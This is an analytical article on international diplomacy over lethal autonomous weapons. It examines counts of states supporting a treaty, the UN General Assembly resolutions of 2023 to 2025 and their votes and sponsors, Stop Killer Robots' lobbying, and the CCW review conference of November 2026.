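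The same sentence could therefore justify including China in a count of states that generally support a treaty and leaving it out of a count of states ready to negotiate now. A treaty on use alone would also let China keep building the weapons that the campaign wants to stop. Fleck does not list China among the twelve opponents, but its absence from that list does not show that it is ready to negotiate.

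### Votes and signatures

A vote for a resolution is even weaker evidence of support for a treaty. In 2023 the United States voted for the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons while opposing a treaty on them. It could do both because the resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and did not start negotiations. The United States had opposed a treaty since at least August 2019, when it joined Russia in calling one "premature". Edwards describes a November 2026 working paper in which it proposed five more years of expert work on a non-binding instrument.

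In 2026, 163 states voted for that year's resolution, while Automated Decision Research counted 130 states as supporters of a legally binding instrument. At least 33 of the states that voted in favour were therefore not counted as supporters. The true number is probably higher, because some supporters will have been absent or unable to vote.

A state's signature on a joint statement is more informative, because the state has agreed to particular words. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the GGE's draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. Forty-four states signed a written version that November. Together the two texts had 46 different signatories. At the session of March 2026 another 26 countries took the same position, some of them through the African Group. Four more joined Brazil's updated statement that September, bringing the total to 76.

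This tally grew by 30 in nine months, while general support for a treaty barely changed. Automated Decision Research acknowledges that some of the 76 have not explicitly supported a legal instrument, so the tally includes governments that the broader count leaves out. Article 36 reports that France, Germany and 12 other NATO members joined the Brazilian-led group, and that the United Kingdom did not. By signing, France showed that it was willing to negotiate from the draft, which is a real change from 2020, when the campaign listed it as an opponent, but it did not commit to a binding result.

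Of the 76 states, 70 are parties to the CCW. On the campaign's reading of Article 8, 65 parties would be enough to start negotiations without consensus. But the states behind Brazil's statement asked for negotiations "within the CCW" and promised to work towards a "consensus outcome", so some might refuse to go ahead over the objections of Russia or the United States. The tally shows that a majority of parties accepted the text as a starting point. A formal proposal under Article 8 would test whether they also accept starting negotiations without consensus.

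### Does counting treaty supporters hide agreement?

Blanchard and Goussac (2025), two researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, argue in *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the debate is falsely framed as a choice between a treaty and no treaty, although states already share some common ground. In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, Blanchard describes policymakers as stuck on whether to negotiate a treaty and urges them to embrace nuance.

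The campaign's own figures give some support to the objection. In 2020 only 30 of the 97 countries in Human Rights Watch's survey had called for a ban, but the great majority considered human decision-making, control or judgement critical to whether a weapon is acceptable. Bulgaria, for instance, had not backed a ban treaty but insisted that a human must make the final decision to take a life. A list of states that support a ban groups Bulgaria with governments that see much less need for limits, since it leaves them all out. The database has the same problem, because it sorts states by their position on the question that divides them most.

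Stop Killer Robots' *Convergences in state positions on human control* sets out to show that governments using different adjectives, such as "meaningful", "sufficient" and "appropriate", often have similar requirements in mind. Late in 2025 the campaign argued that there was already enough agreement to start negotiating, and in August 2026 it told governments that they should reach any further agreement through negotiations. It was prepared to begin from a draft that does not prohibit systems designed to target people, and to press for that prohibition, one of its central demands, during the talks.

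The tally of 76 states counts agreement on substance, which answers the charge that the campaign overlooks it. The tally does not resolve the dispute over whether the rules should be legally binding. The United States argues that states could adopt non-binding rules faster and update them more easily, and that a treaty would create separate rules for the countries that ratified it. The campaign accepts nothing less than negotiations on a binding text. Brazil's statement does not settle the matter, because the 47 states behind it asked for negotiations on "an instrument" and left open whether it should be binding.

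## The 2022 joint statement and the resolutions of 2023 to 2026

In October 2022 Austria read out a joint statement on autonomous weapons to the First Committee on behalf of 70 states. The signatories wanted governments to agree on rules and limits for these weapons and to keep humans responsible for the use of force. They did not call for negotiations on a legally binding instrument, the campaign's main demand. They left open what form the rules should take, so governments that disagreed about a treaty could all sign.

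A joint statement is a speech that the committee does not vote on. Austria led both the 2022 joint statement and, a year later, the first resolution on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023) describes the resolution as building on the statement. More than twice as many states voted for the resolution as had signed the statement, though voting for a resolution is a weaker commitment than signing a statement.

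### The resolutions and their votes

Austria tabled the 2023, 2024 and 2025 drafts with a changing group of co-sponsors. The votes below are in the order yes, no, abstain.

| Year | First Committee | General Assembly | New step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | L.56: 164–5–8 | Resolution 78/241: 152–4–11 | A report by the Secretary-General |
| 2024 | L.77: 161–3–13 | Resolution 79/62: 166–3–15 | Two days of consultations in New York |
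| 2025 | L.41: 156–5–8 | Resolution 80/57: 164–6–7 | None; states called for the Geneva draft to be completed |

In the 2023 resolution, states asked the Secretary-General to collect views on autonomous weapons from governments, international organisations, the Red Cross, NGOs, scientists and industry. They also made the subject a separate item on the next year's agenda. The Secretary-General's report came out in July 2024. According to its summary, reprinted in WFUNA's *WIMUN New York 2026 Study Guide* (2025), it covers definitions, concerns and possible benefits, states' deliberations, next steps and the Secretary-General's own conclusions. It consolidates governments' submissions, "without prejudice to their individual positions".

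In the 2024 resolution, states agreed to hold open informal consultations in New York in 2025 to discuss that report, including issues that the GGE had not discussed in detail. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) names ethics and human rights as two such issues. The sponsors did not want to set up a rival to the Geneva talks, so the consultations were to be held "in full complementarity with" the GGE's work and to support its mandate. They had no power to negotiate.

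In May 2025, 96 states, about half of the UN's membership, attended consultations in New York. Later that year the General Assembly noted the consultations "with appreciation". Russia told the First Committee that they had amounted to a limited number of states repeating well-known positions. Russia may be right about the repetition, since two days of general discussion rarely change a government's mind. But the consultations were also open to states outside the CCW, which have no vote in Geneva.

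The UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, was more cautious. It "encourages" states to hold "further exchanges" but sets no date, place or format. It mainly asks the CCW's parties to work towards completing the set of elements "with a view to future negotiations". The parties had already given the GGE that task in 2023, so the Assembly was endorsing work in progress. The Assembly also affirmed that international law, including human rights law, applies to autonomous weapons systems.

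The sponsors had also softened a passage on a treaty. In 2024 states noted the Secretary-General's repeated calls "to urgently conclude negotiations" of a legally binding instrument. In 2025 they noted calls "to commence negotiations", and added his remark that the CCW's work was moving in the right direction. Neither version commits a government to anything, but the change is awkward for the campaign because the Secretary-General had originally called for a finished instrument by 2026.

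The committee was willing to approve new meetings that year. It adopted the separate Dutch and South Korean draft on military AI, which included three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026, by 163 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The sponsors of the autonomous weapons text probably wanted to avoid disrupting the GGE in the last year of its mandate. The campaign similarly saw their draft as an attempt to show support for the group without prejudging its outcome.

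Stop Killer Robots counted 163 states in favour in the committee's autumn 2026 vote, seven more than in 2025. Its headline gave only the yes votes, so readers cannot tell from it whether opposition grew or shrank.

### Who sponsored them

The list of sponsors changed more than the votes did. Including Austria, 43 states sponsored the 2023 draft, 27 the 2024 draft and 31 the 2025 draft. Fifteen of the 2023 sponsors were NATO members, including Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Norway. Three NATO members sponsored the 2024 draft, and Belgium was the only one to sponsor the 2025 draft. Brazil joined the sponsors in 2024, and Colombia, Cuba and Venezuela joined in 2025.

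One likely reason some sponsors dropped out is that the 2024 text created a second forum for the subject, which governments that preferred Geneva may not have wanted to promote. The Netherlands had a further reason, since it was chairing the GGE by then. Dropping out as a sponsor is much milder than voting no, and only three states voted against the 2024 draft.

The official catalogue entry for the 2025 UN General Assembly resolution lists Russia and China as "additional sponsors". This is almost certainly a mistake, at least for Russia, which had asked for votes on the text and voted against it. The draft of 14 October 2025 had 21 sponsors, and neither country is among the ten that the campaign lists as joining later.

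### Why the two votes in a year differ

The committee and Assembly totals differ mainly because different numbers of states take part in each vote. In 2024, 177 states took part in the committee's vote and 184 in the Assembly's. The seven extra states could account for the whole difference of five more votes in favour and two more abstentions. Participation also rose between the two votes in 2025, from 169 to 177. In 2023 it fell from 177 to 167, perhaps because the Assembly did not vote until 22 December.

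Delegations also miss votes by accident. The UN General Assembly's official list of the committee's 2025 votes includes a note that Niger later said it had intended to vote for a draft on banning the use of nuclear weapons. The published total remained at 113. A state can also change its position between the two votes, but small differences in the totals are poor evidence of such a change.

Anyone comparing years therefore needs to use figures from the same body. Between 2023 and 2025, votes in favour fell from 164 to 156 in the committee but rose from 152 to 164 in the Assembly. A campaigner and an opponent could each cite accurate figures for the trend that suits their case.

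### What opponents objected to

Russia voted against all three resolutions. The United States voted for the first and against the third. In 2025, Russia, the United States and Iran asked for votes on the draft or on parts of it, and the results show which passages were most contested. The vote totals below come from Reaching Critical Will and are matched here with the paragraphs of the adopted text.

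| Paragraph of the 2025 draft | Committee vote |
|---|---|
| International law applies to autonomous weapons systems | 140–0–9 |
| Civil society and others have made valuable contributions | 142–0–8 |
| The Secretary-General has called for a legally binding instrument | 135–3–14 |
| The Secretary-General's report and the New York consultations | 137–1–15 |
| CCW parties should complete the elements, with a view to negotiations | 135–5–13 |
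| Autonomous weapons stay on the agenda for 2026 | 140–4–8 |

No state voted against the paragraph on international law. The request to complete the elements received the most votes against, and it was the only paragraph in which states described future negotiations as their own goal. The paragraph on the New York consultations drew the most abstentions. Some governments seem to have objected more to moving toward negotiations and to adding a second forum than to the idea that legal limits exist. But votes on single paragraphs do not show motives, and a state may abstain because of one phrase.

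Ten delegations explained their votes on the text: Russia, Iran, the United States, Austria, Liberia, Indonesia, China, Israel, India and the United Kingdom, which spoke for a group of states. Three critics of General Assembly action in this field also explained their reasoning at length on 6 November 2025, when the committee considered the separate draft on military AI. Their speeches, recorded in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), are indirect evidence about autonomous weapons, but several of the arguments apply to those weapons too.

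Russia argued that the draft on military AI promoted an exclusively Western approach and exaggerated the risks. It said AI can make weapons systems more effective and errors less likely. It called the assertion that human rights law applies to military AI counterproductive, and it objected to the participation of NGOs. It also doubted the value of more informal consultations, citing the New York meeting as an example, and complained that the plans for the next round did not settle who could observe or how participants would approve a final report.

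Belarus wanted states to use existing bodies, including the GGE, and said the draft lacked clear definitions. Iran thought it premature to claim that international law fully applied to AI, and insisted that a few countries should not monopolise new technologies. Both said they would abstain on the draft as a whole.

The procedural complaints have some merit, because a meeting without an agreed format or outcome can easily become a series of prepared speeches. But Russia and Belarus prefer forums that work by consensus, where either country could block a text. Russia also claims that AI reduces errors. If that is true of some systems, it is a reason to regulate those systems differently, which the two-tier approach allows.

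### The campaign's part in the drafting

The campaign and the sponsoring states use much of the same language, which shows that ideas have spread but not that campaigners help to write the states' texts. For example, the phrase "two-tier approach" is in the campaign's demands and in the resolutions of 2024 and 2025, but the resolutions use it to describe what the Secretary-General has called for.

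The campaign's own accounts suggest that governments wrote the resolutions. In 2023 Stop Killer Robots wrote that "a cross-regional group of states" had developed the text, with consultations in Geneva and New York. In 2024 it said that the main sponsors had "clearly" gone to lengths to make the draft support the GGE's mandate, which reads like an observer's description of someone else's draft. The campaign also blamed a few highly militarised states, which it did not name, for demanding changes that narrowed the text.

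The evidence for other kinds of influence is much better. The campaign lobbied openly, and in an October 2025 speech it urged states to vote for the draft. It also gave procedural advice. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) gave governments a timeline for the rest of the year along with its arguments for negotiating. After each vote, the campaign published the result with a list of sponsors, and its research team publicised the joint statement that Brazil had read for 42 states.

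Campaigners also comment on drafts, at least in Geneva. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) describes an online meeting in January 2026 at which the group's chair took observers, including civil society groups, through changes to the draft elements. On 1 September, Bonnie Docherty told the group that its structure of prohibitions and regulations was "a valuable framework", according to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Comments like these may well alter a text, but the chair and the states decide what goes in.

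There is good evidence that the campaign lobbies and advises states, but no public record shows it drafting the 2022 joint statement, Brazil's statement or any of the resolutions. This doesn't rule out a role in the drafting, since diplomats negotiate such texts in informal meetings and by email, and a government that accepted a sentence from an NGO would have little reason to say so publicly.

Comparing the campaign's demands with the results shows the limits of its influence but does not settle the question either. In 2023 it said that the resolution did "not go far enough to call for negotiations". In 2024 and 2025 it called it "extremely disappointing" that states had not reflected the majority's desire to launch negotiations urgently. In *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), Stop Killer Robots also regretted that states had not mandated further consultations.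 It had asked for those and for a goal of negotiating in 2026.

Stop Killer Robots welcomed the draft resolution in October 2025, while it was still seeking votes, and expressed disappointment with the text after the committee had adopted it. This is ordinary lobbying, but it makes the campaign's statements after a vote a better guide to its real opinion of a resolution.

### The review conference of November 2026

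The CCW's parties finished the work the Assembly had asked them to complete, at least formally, in early September 2026. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announcing that 128 states had reached consensus in the GGE. The next decision was up to the treaty's review conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November.

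Before it opened, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed launching negotiations, but the proposal failed. All of them except Panama had sponsored the General Assembly resolutions of 2024 and 2025, so largely the same group was now asking in Geneva for a step it had left out of those resolutions.

According to Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official speaking in a personal capacity, Russia blocked the conference's opening session in a dispute over the European Union's speaking rights. He said delegates spent the week in informal talks and never formally adopted an agenda (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*).

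After a last night of talks, the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. The conference president, Julien Thoni, told reporters that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". Rauf says the parties also dropped the words "prohibitions and restrictions" at Russia's insistence. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that Thoni still expected the work to establish which weapons international humanitarian law forbids and which states can regulate. This is close to the two-tier approach, but it is Thoni's interpretation, not agreed text.

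Since 2023 the GGE had been formulating "elements of an instrument", and under the new mandate the parties have agreed to produce the instrument itself. "Dead end", in Deen's headline, is therefore too strong. But the parties have not decided whether the instrument will be legally binding, and one government can still block it. The Associated Press's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" while acknowledging that others might see the glass as half empty.

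Stop Killer Robots said that states had adopted "a watered-down mandate" without a clear path to a legally binding instrument. Its executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, said that the delay put civilians at risk because armed forces were already using autonomous weapons technology on the battlefield. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch called the result "disappointing". Governments had given themselves two years to work on an instrument, but had not agreed on its legal status. The campaign had thought a treaty needed only one year.
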